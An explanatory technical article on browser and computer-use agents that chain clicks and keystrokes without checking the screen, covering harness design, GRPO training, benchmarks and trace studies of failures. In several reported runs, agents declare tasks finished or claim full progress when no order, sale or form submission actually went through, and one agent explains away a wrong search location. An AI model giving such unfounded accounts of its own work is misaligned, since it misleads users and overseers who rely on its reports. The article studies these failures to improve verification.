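# Web agents that chain actions without checking the screen, and training them to verify each step

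## How a browser agent observes and acts

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in a web browser through clicks, keystrokes and other actions. The user asks in ordinary words for a product, a booking or a piece of information. Many recent web agents run on a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, so they can work from a screenshot of the page. A program called the harness performs the actions the model writes down and sends back a picture of the result.

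These agents often move on to the next action without checking that the last one worked. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its current guide for developers building on Claude models, warns that "Claude sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results". This can happen because the model has no new screenshot of the page, or because it has one but draws no conclusion from it. How a run works explains why these two cases need different remedies.

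### A task in four steps

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes small web agents trained on live websites and reproduces the record of one short run. The agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to ZIP code 98011 on Healthgrades, an American directory of doctors and dentists.

At the start, the harness sends the model the task, a screenshot and a few lines of text, such as the page's address and the list of open tabs. The model replies with its reasoning and then one or more instructions in a fixed format, such as a click at specific screen coordinates. The harness carries them out and sends a new screenshot with its next request. This cycle repeats until the model issues a "done" instruction with its answer or reaches the limit, which Yang and colleagues set at 30 rounds for most of their tests. The dentist run took four rounds.

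| Step | Actions in the model's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click the search box; type "dentist"; press Enter | A list of dentists in Quincy, Washington |
| 2 | Click the Rating filter | No new page |
| 3 | Click the five-star option; click Apply | Two five-star dentists, still in Quincy |
| 4 | Done, with a final answer | The run ended |

The agent named a dentist 0.2 miles away, but the address in its answer had the ZIP code 98848. The agent had not set the search location to 98011, so the site searched around Quincy, and the automatic judge marked the run as a failure.

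The run contains seven atomic actions across four steps. An atomic action is a single operation, such as a click, a typed string, a key press or a scroll. A step is one call to the model, which receives an observation and returns one or more atomic actions. The observation is whatever the harness shows the model of the current state, whether a screenshot, text from the page or both. There are more actions than steps because steps 1 and 3 each held more than one action. Action chaining means executing several atomic actions from one step without showing the model a new observation in between, and harnesses differ in how much of it they allow. Chaining saves time. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that every pass through the loop requires processing the page and running the model again, and that booking a trip or completing a checkout can take tens of interactions.

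Action counts need some care because designers define "one action" differently. In *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a single "Input" action selects a text box, deletes its contents and types new text. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) includes the click that selects a field in the typing action, for efficiency. Either system would count the first two actions of the dentist run as one. An agent can therefore act twice between screenshots even when its log shows one action per step.

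### What a screenshot leaves out

Researchers usually describe this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepShop*, use it for shopping agents, and Yang and colleagues use it for web agents in general. At step $t$ the website is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything that bears on what happens next. The model does not receive $s_t$. It receives an observation $o_t$, which shows part of it. A screenshot may not make clear which input field has the keyboard focus or which page element lies under a given point, and it shows nothing of what the site's server has stored. From the task and the history of observations and actions so far, the model picks an action $a_t$, and the site moves to a new state:

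$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the next state comes from a probability distribution, so the model's action does not fully determine it. Clicking a filter button may open the menu, or it may do nothing because a pop-up has just appeared over the page.

If a step contains a chain of $n$ actions, the site passes through $n-1$ intermediate states that the model never observes. The model chooses the whole chain based on $o_t$, so every action after the first depends on a prediction of what the page will look like by then.

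Harnesses return a message after each action, but the message may not show whether the action worked. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a desktop harness that replies to each successful action with a success mark. The mark means only that the harness delivered the input, so the model must judge whether the input had the intended effect. Anthropic tells developers that a bare "OK" is a sufficient reply to a click. Such replies allow silent failures, in which an action has no effect, or the wrong effect, and the harness returns no error. Yang and colleagues wrote rules to expose some of these failures. Their harness compares the page before and after each action and adds a note if, for example, a field contains "New York, NY" instead of the text that the agent typed. After a click that opened nothing, the harness adds a note that no navigation occurred, but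 the message still begins with "Succeed".

Screenshots take up a lot of a model's input, which further limits how many it can see at once. In the work of He and colleagues, the model saw the three most recent observations. Yang and colleagues kept only the latest screenshot, along with the model's earlier reasoning and the harness's messages, and found no consistent gain from keeping two. With one screenshot, the model cannot directly compare the page before and after an action. It has to rely on what it wrote earlier about the previous page and what it meant to achieve.

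### Not looking and not checking

In control engineering, an open-loop controller follows its plan without feedback, like a toaster that heats for two minutes whatever the state of the bread. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, uses measured results to choose its next action. A web agent is open-loop within a step and can be closed-loop from one step to the next. Anthropic's interface treats a screenshot as an action the model can request and returns the results of a group of actions together. A screenshot taken between two clicks in the same group therefore reaches the model too late to affect the second click.

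In one kind of failure, the agent performs an action that depends on an earlier one, but the model receives no observation between the two. Step 3 of the dentist run carried this risk because the agent clicked the five-star option and then Apply without taking a new screenshot. Both clicks worked, but if the first had landed on a neighbouring option, the second would have applied the wrong filter, and the next screenshot would still have shown a plausible list of dentists.

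The other failure is not checking, where the model receives the observation but continues as if it showed the intended result. The dentist run failed this way. The search in step 1 failed silently, returning dentists in the wrong place and no error. More frequent screenshots would not have helped, because the model received a screenshot of the Quincy results before step 2 and had two more chances to notice the mistake before it answered. Its final reasoning even placed Quincy in the "zip code 98011 area".

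Agents that chain actions without checking the screen lack verification, which means comparing the state after an action with the state the action should have produced. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) makes this step explicit. With each action, the model writes down an expected effect, which predicts how the screen will change. At the next step, it must first state whether the new screen matches. The model needs a new screen to do this, but receiving one doesn't guarantee that it will check.

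In practice, the two failures also reinforce each other. Yang and colleagues read 100 failed runs and found interaction errors in which the agent did not notice that a filter had never taken effect. They think such errors are more likely when several actions run before the next observation. This is plausible because the screenshot at the end of a chain shows only the combined result, so the model has to work out which action failed.

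### How training shapes an agent

Developers mostly adapt a general vision-language model to browser work in one or both of two ways. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate examples. Developers collect records of successful runs and, for each step, adjust the model so that the recorded response becomes more probable, given everything that came before it. Yang and colleagues had a much larger model attempt each task four times, used GPT-4.1 to decide which attempts had succeeded, and kept 412 successful runs, taking the shortest where a task had several. Training a model of 4 billion parameters on these runs raised its average success rate on three benchmarks from 39.3% to 52.0%. A larger set of about 1,900 examples, chosen less strictly, was a worse basis for the training that followed. Yang and colleagues suspect that too much imitation leaves a model less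 able to change.

In reinforcement learning, the model has no example to copy. It attempts tasks itself, and the training algorithm makes the behavior in the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the outcome. Yang and colleagues gave a run a reward of 1 if a judge model classified the task as completed, based on the final answer, the last three screenshots and the action history. Other runs got 0, or −1 if they ended early after repeated formatting errors. Some methods add a separate reward when the agent correctly judges its last action.

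A reward of 1 means little on its own, since the task may have been easy. Older algorithms train a second model, the critic, to estimate how well a run should have gone. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024, does without the critic. It has the model attempt the same task several times and, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, values each attempt only in relation to its peers. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

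$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose an agent tries the dentist task four times. In one attempt it notices the wrong town, enters the ZIP code and succeeds. The other three attempts fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If three of the four had succeeded, each success would get about 0.58 and the failure about −1.73. A rare success therefore has a larger effect on the model's training than a common one. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Yang and colleagues discard such groups.

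The algorithm then raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To keep each update small, Yang and colleagues' version stops raising the probability of a piece of text once it reaches 1.28 times its old value, and stops lowering it once it falls to 0.8 times. They used groups of five attempts, and this stage raised the average success rate of their 4-billion-parameter model from 52.0% to 68.4%.

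The same advantage applies to every step of an attempt. If an agent chains three actions without checking the screen and they happen to work, those actions get as much credit as the careful steps around them. Outcome rewards can teach an agent to check only to the extent that attempts with checking succeed more often than attempts at the same task without it.

### The test sets

Three of the common benchmarks use live websites, where pages change and actions fail for reasons outside anyone's control. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites and rates their difficulty by how many steps a person needs. Online-Mind2Web is harder than WebVoyager. An agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result solved 22% of a sample of its tasks, compared with 51% of a sample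 from WebVoyager. DeepShop has 150 shopping requests that combine product attributes, search filters and sorting preferences.

Other benchmarks run in environments that the testers control. OSWorld-Verified is a 2025 revision of XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a set of 369 tasks on desktop computers. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports some 300 repairs and puts human performance at about 72%. AndroidWorld, by Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded by inspecting the internal state of an emulated phone. MiniWoB++, which dates from *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), is a collection of small artificial web pages with tasks that range from clicking a button to filling in a form.

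Li and colleagues took a year to collect AndroidControl, a set of 15,283 recorded demonstrations by people using 833 Android apps. The next screen in a recording is always the one that followed the person's action, so a model tested on these recordings never receives the screen that its own mistaken click would have produced.

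## How several actions run between two screenshots

In the dentist run, the model could chain actions because the harness accepts a list of actions from each call. Other harnesses run only one action per call, so the model receives a new screenshot before choosing each action.

### Interfaces that accept a list of actions

The dentist run used the harness from OpenWebRL, the training system that Yang and colleagues built. The harness gives the model 13 tools for using the mouse and keyboard, navigating pages, managing browser tabs, waiting, and ending the run with an answer. It runs all the tool calls in a response in order, then returns a short message about each and one new screenshot.

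Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop with the same 13 tools in *Orchard*. They chose a generic loop over a specialised browser harness so that their results would reflect the training rather than the software around the model. *Orchard* is weak evidence that the design is widespread, because the two projects share several authors and report identical scores for their 4-billion-parameter browser agents.

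Browser Use, an open-source framework for web agents, also accepts lists of actions. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used it to test models on 2,910 short tasks, each built around one interface component such as a date picker or a filterable table. Each model turn in Browser Use could contain up to four actions, so the limit of 20 turns allowed up to 80 actions. The three other set-ups allowed exactly one action per turn. The six models tested in all four set-ups each did best with Browser Use. GPT-5.4, for example, passed 90.4% of the tasks with Browser Use and at most 83.8% in the other set-ups. Browser Use also gave the models more tools and more information about the page, so these results do not show that chaining helps.

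Developers can turn chaining off in Browser Use. The experiments in *Back to Basics* (2026) ran version 0.13.3 of the framework with one action per response. In the version that *AgentTell* (2026) documents, the model must provide a list of at least one action and one sentence on whether the last action succeeded. That requirement prompts the model to check, but after a chain of four actions, the sentence may not cover the first three.

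OpenAI's computer-use tool used to return one action at a time and can now return several. In Microsoft's guide to the earlier version, developers execute the action, take a screenshot, send it back and repeat. Some developers found this slow, and one asked in a forum thread titled *How to enable multi-action response with CUA model?* whether a single response could both type "Emma Watson" and press Enter. In OpenAI's *Computer use* guide for the current tool, developers run every action in the returned list, in order, and then send back the updated screen. OpenAI shut down the older preview model on July 23, 2026, according to Orgo, a company that provides cloud computers for agents. Anthropic's tool can also handle a group of actions before the model sees any result.

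OpenAI documents another method, in which the model writes JavaScript and the developer's program runs it in a sandbox. One script can contain many browser actions and check the page between them, which a list of clicks and keystrokes cannot do.

### Fewer calls to the model

Designers let agents chain actions mainly because model calls are slow. Yang and colleagues intended chains for short, predictable sequences, such as clicking a search box, entering a query and pressing Enter, which one model call can cover. They write that if each action needed its own call, round trips between model and browser would take up most of the time in a run on a live website.

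Websites often require several small actions for one useful change. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on ten websites that the researchers had built. Their software recorded each mouse or keyboard action and each meaningful change, such as running a search or opening a product page. The agents averaged between 1.5 and 2.7 actions per change. Some of those actions were wasted, but even a perfect agent has to click and type before it can search.

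Form filling offers larger savings. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) describes the commercial agent of his company, FillApp, which can send several actions in one call. On a form with 28 fields, grouping actions cut the calls from 38 to 10 and the time by more than half. Vardanyan gives no error rates for this comparison, so it is unclear whether grouping led to more mistakes.

Vardanyan also recorded a complete shopping task in which GPT-5.1 had to find the cheapest products in an online store and put them in the cart. The agent succeeded, performing 43 actions in 23 browser calls, so 20 of the actions followed another action in the same call, before the model had received any result from that call. The agent made the most observations during the uncertain part of the task, when it was comparing prices and opened pages with single clicks. It grouped its actions once it had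 identified the products it wanted.

The model chains actions partly because developers ask it to. In its standing instructions, FillApp tells the model that each call takes about three to five seconds and that it should "batch actions aggressively". Vardanyan reports that agents often worked step by step without such information about time. A developer who wants more checking can therefore begin by removing the instruction to batch actions.

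### A chain that breaks

Suppose a search form has two boxes side by side, one for a medical specialty and one for a location. The location box already contains the user's town. To search for dentists, the model returns three actions: click the specialty box, type "dentist", and press Enter. The click lands slightly too far to the right. The table shows how a harness like OpenWebRL's would run the chain, with messages modelled on those Yang and colleagues describe.

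| Action | What the model intended | What happens | Message from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Select the specialty box | The cursor goes to the location box | Click on the location box succeeded |
| Type "dentist" | Fill in the specialty | "dentist" replaces the user's town | Typed "dentist" into the location box |
| Press Enter | Search for dentists in the town | The site searches for a place called "dentist" | Enter pressed; a new page opened |

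Only the first action itself went wrong. The browser typed exactly the text it received, and Enter submitted the form as it should. None of the three actions caused an error that could have stopped the chain.

The first message shows the mistake, since it names the wrong box. But the model receives it only after Enter has submitted the form, along with the other two messages and the new screenshot. If the harness returned only "OK" for each action, the model would have to infer the mistake from the screenshot. The screenshot might show an empty list, which a hasty agent could take to mean that the town has no dentists. It might also show dentists somewhere else, if the site ignores an unknown place name and uses a default.

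A search is easy to repeat, but the same slip can do lasting damage on other pages, where Enter may send a chat message or submit an order. If the click lands on blank space, often no field is selected and the text isn't entered anywhere. On sites with single-key shortcuts, the typed letters can then trigger commands.

### What the next action depends on

The example failed because of keyboard focus, which determines where typed text goes. OpenWebRL's typing tool takes only the text. It clears whichever field has the focus and types there, so its success depends on the click before it. The typing action in OpenAI's interface also contains only text. The typing tool in Vardanyan's agent also takes a reference number for the target field, so it doesn't depend on an earlier click. The agent's key-press tool takes only a key, so pressing Enter still depends on where the focus is.

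When a model chains clicks using screen coordinates, it takes every position from the screenshot it had before the first click. If that click opens a banner that pushes the rest of the page down, the second click lands on whatever has moved into its target's place. Coordinates can also be wrong from the start. Orgo warns developers who shrink a screenshot before sending it to the model to scale the model's coordinates back up. Otherwise, every click falls short of its target and "nothing errors".

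Reference numbers let an agent act on page elements without using coordinates, but the numbers can go out of date. In Vardanyan's example, the number 10 refers to a "Cancel" button, and after the page changes it may refer to a "Delete" button. His harness attaches a version number to each reference and rejects any action whose version doesn't match the current page. The agent then gets an error message and a fresh description of the page. With an unversioned reference, it might delete something without any warning.

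When an action opens a new page, the next action has to wait for it to load. A click that comes too early may hit the old page, or a half-loaded one on which the button doesn't work yet. A chain can include a pause, but the model has to decide in advance how long to wait. Vardanyan's agent has a more reliable tool, which waits until text specified by the model appears or disappears. The harness checks the page for the model, but only for that text. Chung and colleagues let the page settle after every action before taking the next screenshot.

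Actions can also depend on a menu, whose options can be clicked only while it is open. In the dentist run, the agent could hardly have opened the Rating filter and chosen the five-star option in one step, because the first screenshot did not show where the option would appear. It could click the option and then Apply in one step because the menu stayed open and the Apply button did not move.

In that run, the first chain ended with Enter and the second with Apply, and both actions loaded new results. The harness in *WebChallenger* (2026) follows a similar rule. It combines sequences that only partly change the current page, such as opening a dropdown or filling in a form field by field. It keeps actions that lead to a different page separate, so the agent always makes a new decision after one. The harness can call the model again while carrying out a combined sequence, so these sequences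 are not necessarily blind.

Vardanyan intends grouped actions for work that doesn't need checking along the way, such as filling in several fields of a form. If each action names its own field, a mistake in the surname field need not affect the postcode field. But choosing a country may replace the list of regions below it, so the next action depends on a list the model has not seen.

### The odds of a whole chain

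A small calculation shows how quickly errors accumulate. If each action succeeds with probability $p$, and the outcome of one has no influence on the others, a chain of $k$ actions succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{chain succeeds}) = p^k$$

If each action is correct 95% of the time, a chain of three is fully correct with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$, so about one chain in seven contains an error. For four actions, the most Browser Use could take in one turn in *ComponentBench*, the probability is about 0.815. Guan and colleagues make the same calculation for longer tasks: five critical interactions, each with an 80% chance of success, give about a 33% chance of completing the task.

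Real actions influence one another, so $p^k$ is only a rough guide. If each action in the three-action search succeeds 95% of the time when everything before it worked, and never otherwise, the whole chain still succeeds 85.7% of the time. But the last action, pressing Enter to submit the form, now fails in every failed chain. That is 14.3% of all chains, compared with 5% if the actions were independent.

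The 95% may be too high, because a success rate measured with a new screenshot before every action applies to an agent that can see its target. Later in a chain, the agent acts on a page it has only predicted, so its chance of success can drop even when the earlier actions worked.

Errors with a common cause can instead raise a chain's success rate. Suppose a scaling fault affects 5% of chains and spoils every click in them, while all other chains work perfectly. Each click then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does a chain of three. That is higher than the 85.7% expected if clicks failed independently, but an agent that repeats a click under the same fault will keep missing.

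None of this arithmetic requires the actions to share a step. An agent that receives a screenshot after every action, but never corrects anything, has the same $p^k$ if its actions are equally reliable. A screenshot improves the odds through repairs. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent notices a failed action and fixes it before going on. Each action then ends well with probability $p + (1-p)r$, and a sequence of $k$ actions with probability

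$$\bigl(p + (1-p)\,r\bigr)^k$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, each action ends well 99% of the time, and three in a row succeed about 97% of the time. If the agent looks at every screenshot but notices nothing, $r$ is zero and the success rate for three actions falls back to 85.7%. The formula assumes a mistake can still be repaired, so it does not cover a message the agent has already sent.

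## What unchecked actions look like in recorded runs

The formula at the end of the last section depends on $r$, the chance that an agent notices a failed action and repairs it. Researchers can't get $r$ from a success rate alone, so they read traces. A trace records what the model received at each step of a run, the reasoning it wrote, the actions it chose and the messages that came back. When an agent doesn't notice a failed action, the trace often shows this a few steps later, because the agent's reasoning no longer matches the page.

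### Signs in a trace

The easiest sign to recognise is the same click repeated on a page that doesn't change. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found many such loops in the runs of a 4-billion-parameter web agent they had trained on recordings from thousands of websites. The agent performed one action per step, so it received a new screenshot after every click, but it still clicked the same coordinates four or more times. Tang and colleagues think the first click missed its target and the agent didn't notice that nothing had happened.

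Repeating an action is evidence of a failure to check only if the page stays the same. An agent looking for a date in May might click "next month" five times in a calendar, and each click advances the calendar as intended.

The actions in a loop can also differ. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to cut the price of a $50 lamp by 10%. The agent types 45 into the price field but doesn't click Save. At the next step it reads 45 in the field, mistakes that for the current price and types 40.50. Then it makes the same mistake again and types 36.45. Each action looks like progress, but the shop still charges $50. If the agent eventually clicks Save, the lamp goes on sale at the wrong price.

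*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović et al., 2026) describes similar confusion in agents that rewrote their plan at every step. These agents often got into loops, lost track of their progress or marked parts of a task as completed too early. This comes from a qualitative reading of traces on 158 tasks that agents without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts.

An agent can also stop before submitting a form. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to produce a sales report for February. It entered the right dates but stopped without running the report, although its notes recorded substantial progress. Such mistakes are easy to miss because a completed form can look much the same before and after submission. A confirmation message is better evidence that the submission worked, and the record stored by the site is better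 still.

When a filter hasn't been applied, the agent's reasoning doesn't match the screenshot. The agent writes that it will now compare the products under $50, while the list on the screen still contains products at $80. An agent that checks the screen can change its approach. In two shopping runs that Yang and colleagues reproduce, the agent gave up on filters and sorting options that weren't working and opened individual products instead.

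The most serious sign of unchecked actions is a claim of success without evidence. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on BreakingWeb, seven imitation websites for uses such as email, shopping and stock trading. The agents attempted each task twice, once on the normal site and once with an added complication, such as a server error or a false success message.

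In one of the altered tasks, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell the user's worst-performing investment and buy shares in the best-performing one. Its first order failed with a visible server error, so the agent switched to a different order form. Later orders received a false success response and appeared on the page as "pending". After 22 steps, the agent reported that it had sold all 92 shares of an index fund and placed both orders. It had not noticed that no sale or purchase had gone through, and the run passed none of the eight checks.

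### The dentist run in detail

In the dentist run from OpenWebRL, the agent never entered the ZIP code, although the three actions in its first step all worked as intended. The run shows none of the obvious signs of a mistake, as it has no loop or error message and lasts only four steps. The ZIP code belongs to Bothell, a suburb of Seattle on the other side of the Cascade Range from Quincy.

The model received the evidence as text as well as in screenshots. After it pressed Enter, the harness sent a message describing the new page as search results for dentists in Quincy. The message after it applied the five-star filter also mentioned Quincy.

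The agent read the name of the town and explained the mismatch away by assuming, without checking, that Quincy lay in the right area. After that, the distances seemed to support the answer, although the site had measured them from Quincy. It listed one dentist at 0.2 miles and another at 0.6, and the agent chose the nearer.

### How often the signs appear

Four studies have counted failures of this kind, each in its own way.

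Yang and colleagues read 100 failed runs from several versions of their agent on Online-Mind2Web. They attributed 13% of the failures to visual grounding and interaction errors. Grounding means finding the right place on the screen for an action. In these runs, the agent clicked a neighbouring element, missed a small menu or wrongly treated a filter as applied.

Interaction errors make up only 13% of the failures partly because 51% came from access problems, such as pages that didn't load and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. Yang and colleagues did these runs without the paid browser service that solved CAPTCHAs in their official tests. Excluding access problems, interaction errors make up 13 of the remaining 49 failures, about a quarter. Limits in reasoning and knowledge caused 27% of all failures, including cases where the agent met most of the user's requirements but overlooked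 one. The dentist run would fit there, so the 13% doesn't include every failure to check.

Tang and colleagues sampled 100 runs of their agent on the same benchmark and gave each run one label:

- 29% were click loops, with at least four clicks on the same spot and no change on the page.
- 22% were back loops, in which the agent went back to an earlier page three or more times.
- 20% ended in five or more scrolls in a row.
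- 11% ended cleanly, with a final answer or a command to finish.
- The rest ran into access blocks or the step limit, apart from one run with no actions.

These percentages call for caution because the same agent succeeded on 33.3% of the benchmark's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with only 11% of sampled runs ending cleanly. A run may have counted as a loop even if the agent later finished the task. Going back three times can also be a sensible way to compare products. The figure for click loops is the most reliable, since a click loop is defined as one where the page doesn't change.

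Yin and colleagues used a program to sort 3,037 failed runs of nine agents, all from the altered versions of their tasks. Six agents read the page as text and three saw only screenshots. The program labelled a run a retry loop if the agent performed the same type of action on the same element at least five times in a row. It ignored the typed text, so lowering a price five times in a row in the same field would count as a retry loop.

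The program found 790 retry loops. This count can include harmless repetition, because the rule doesn't test whether the page changed. It also leaves out runs in which the agent looped and then declared the task finished with a required change missing, because the program sorted those into another category first.

The three screenshot-only agents produced 667 of the 790 loops. Yin and colleagues classify loops, along with a few runs that broke off, as action failures. Among the screenshot-only agents, these made up 33% of failures with GPT-5.4, 63% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 72% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the page as text, the share was only 3%. The same model can therefore loop often or hardly ever, depending on how it perceives the page and selects its targets.

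The text-based agents mostly failed in another way. In 75% of their failures, they declared the task finished when a required change was missing. They had instructions to verify that the task was complete before finishing, so a general reminder was evidently not enough. The complications affected people less, lowering their first-attempt success rate by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with 18 to 28 points for the text-based agents on the full set.

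Gan and colleagues had human reviewers examine 102 failed runs of GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on self-hosted websites. In each run, the reviewers looked for the first consequential error, defined as "the earliest action, omission, or unsupported belief" that materially lowers the chance of completing the task with the remaining actions. Because the definition includes beliefs, a reviewer can place the error where the agent misread a page, even if the first wrong click came later.

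Of the 102 failed runs, the largest group, with 32, scrolled up and down without finding anything new. Four other groups are closer to unchecked actions: 13 premature answers, 8 incomplete forms, 7 exact repetitions of an action and 4 clicks that changed nothing and that the agent didn't correct. Together these four groups make up another 32 failures, or 31%. That share is approximate, because an agent can also answer too early when it has gathered too little information.

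These failures happened even though an added module checked every action, comparing the intended effect with the observed one and grading the match as "yes", "partial" or "no". Seven of the failed runs still included a claim of 100% progress. Gan and colleagues conclude that such notes are most useful when someone compares them with evidence from the website.

| Study | Runs examined | Actions per response | Main counts |
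|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 100 failed runs on live websites | One or more | 13% grounding and interaction errors |
| Tang and colleagues | 100 sampled runs on live websites | One | 29% click loops, 22% back loops, 11% clean endings |
| Yin and colleagues | 3,037 failed runs on altered websites | One | 790 retry loops; 1,887 runs declared finished with a required change missing |
| Gan and colleagues | 102 failed runs on self-hosted websites | One | 13 premature answers, 8 incomplete forms, 7 exact repetitions, 4 clicks without effect |

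### The missing number for chaining

In three of the four studies, the agents performed one action per response and received a new observation before each decision. The loops and false claims of success in these studies are therefore failures to check the observation. Chaining can't explain them, except perhaps where a single typing action includes a click.

Only Yang and colleagues' agent could chain actions. They think chaining makes interaction errors more likely, but they don't compare error counts for chained and single actions, so the share of failures that chaining causes is mostly unmeasured.

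Lists of error types don't show whether the model had a chance to see a problem before it acted again. A label such as "click without effect" describes only what went wrong on the page.

Richer recordings, like those in *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), would let reviewers see whether an agent really submitted a form. The study tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as making purchases and applying for jobs. For each run, it saved a video, screenshots, the network traffic, the agent's messages and the individual browser actions. It also captured and blocked the final request that would have placed an order or sent an application. If an agent submitted nothing, reviewers still have to work out why, since some agents refused tasks for safety reasons.

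### How to code a trace

A study could measure both failures by having reviewers code each failed run the same way. They should first confirm that the run really failed. In each of four set-ups with GPT-5.5, Gan and colleagues found 9 to 14 successful runs that the automatic evaluator had rejected, often because of the answer's format.

Next, the reviewers find the first consequential error. They can use the evidence rules from the same audit, which give most weight to the state of the website, followed by the screenshots before and after the action, the harness's messages and the final answer. The agent's own notes come last because they may repeat the mistaken belief the reviewers are looking for.

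The reviewer then answers five questions about the error. In the dentist run, the error is the search without a ZIP code.

| Question | Answer for the dentist run |
|---|---|
| What should the action have produced? | A list of dentists near 98011 |
| What did it produce? | A list of dentists in Quincy |
| Did the agent take another action that depended on it before the next observation? | No, the search ended the step |
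| Did the next observation contain evidence of the problem? | Yes, in the screenshot and in the harness's message |
| How did the agent respond to the evidence? | It continued, and later explained the mismatch away |

A "yes" to the third question means that the agent acted without looking. If the evidence was visible and the agent carried on anyway, it failed to check. Both can happen in one run. For example, a chain can hide a misplaced click until the end of the step, and the agent can then ignore the screenshot that shows it. Reviewers should therefore keep all five answers rather than reduce them to a single label.

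Sometimes the next observation doesn't show whether an action worked. A shop's site may confirm a return that its server never stored. In one such BreakingWeb task, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the job finished at step 5 without opening the order to check its status. The agent could get the evidence only by taking another action, not by reading the confirmation page more carefully, so reviewers should count these cases separately.

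Answering the third question also requires a record of individual clicks and keystrokes, because some harnesses combine a click and typing in one action. A reviewer who reads only the model's output would miss a short chain like this.

Counting failures is still not enough, because chains also occur in successful runs. The useful unit is a pair of actions in which the second depends on the first. Suppose reviewers find 100 uncorrected errors in the first action of such pairs, and in 30 of them the agent took the second action without a new observation. If 30% of all pairs ran without an observation in between, chaining made no difference to the error rate. If only 10% did, the rate was almost four times as high in chains:

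$$\frac{30/10}{70/90} \approx 3.9$$

Even a large ratio wouldn't prove that chaining caused the errors, because agents may chain more on some types of page, and those pages may be easier or harder than others. A stronger test would restore the website to its state just before a chain and let the same model continue from there many times, with chaining allowed in half the attempts. The difference in success rate between the two groups would measure the effect of chaining at that point. Live websites rarely allow such a reset, but self-hosted ones do. Yin and colleagues can recreate the same starting state for every run.

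### How far this applies to the strongest models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The most capable models they tested include Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and GPT-5.5. The 29% figure for click loops comes from a model with 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about much larger systems.

False claims of success seem more likely to persist as models improve. On the altered websites of Yin and colleagues, 85% of the runs that GPT-5.4-mini declared finished had failed, as had 54% of those declared finished by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best performer in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed 42% of the tasks that it had solved on the normal site, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4-mini. The altered sites contained deliberate traps, so the rates on ordinary websites are probably lower.

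In its current guide for developers, Anthropic still warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions have worked. The problem has therefore persisted through several generations of models, but the guide doesn't give a rate.

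## Why models assume that their actions worked

The habit has persisted across several generations of models, so it probably comes from how developers train and run them. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together. Experiments support some, while others rest on correlations or on arguments about the effects training should have.

### Training on runs that went well

Most demonstrations come from runs that succeeded, in which nearly every action worked. The model therefore sees few examples in which a failed action changes what it should do next, and it can imitate the data well without checking whether its last action worked.

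The same data may explain the repeated clicks. Suppose an agent clicks "Add to cart" and nothing happens. The new screenshot looks just like the old one, and in the demonstrations the right action on that page was to click "Add to cart". Unless the model takes into account that it has already clicked, it will click again.

*Don't Act Blindly* also blames such loops on the rarity of failures in training, and argues that a model that imitates only successes overfits to "optimistic assumptions". It cites 1,265 task executions in which timeouts from repeated, ineffective actions made up 72.3% of failures. This shows that loops are common, but not what causes them. Somewhat better evidence is the finding that ordinary fine-tuning can make an agent recover from failed actions less often.

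The way developers select demonstrations may add to the problem. For the starting data of OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues kept the shortest successful run of each task and broke ties in favour of the run with less text. This rule removes aimless clicking, but it also removes runs in which the agent corrected a mistake whenever a cleaner run exists. It may favour chaining too, since an agent that clicks, types and presses Enter in one step needs fewer steps than one that checks the screen after each action. This last point is an inference that assumes Yang and colleagues measured length in steps. They did not compare their rule with a random choice among the successful runs.

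A similar error occurs in robotics. Some developers train robots partly on world models, which generate video of what would follow from a robot's action. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered actions that would have succeeded so that they should fail, for example by weakening the robot's grip or making it let go too early. They then checked whether the generated video still showed success, an error they call optimism bias. Nine of the 12 model versions they tested showed the robot failing less than half the time.

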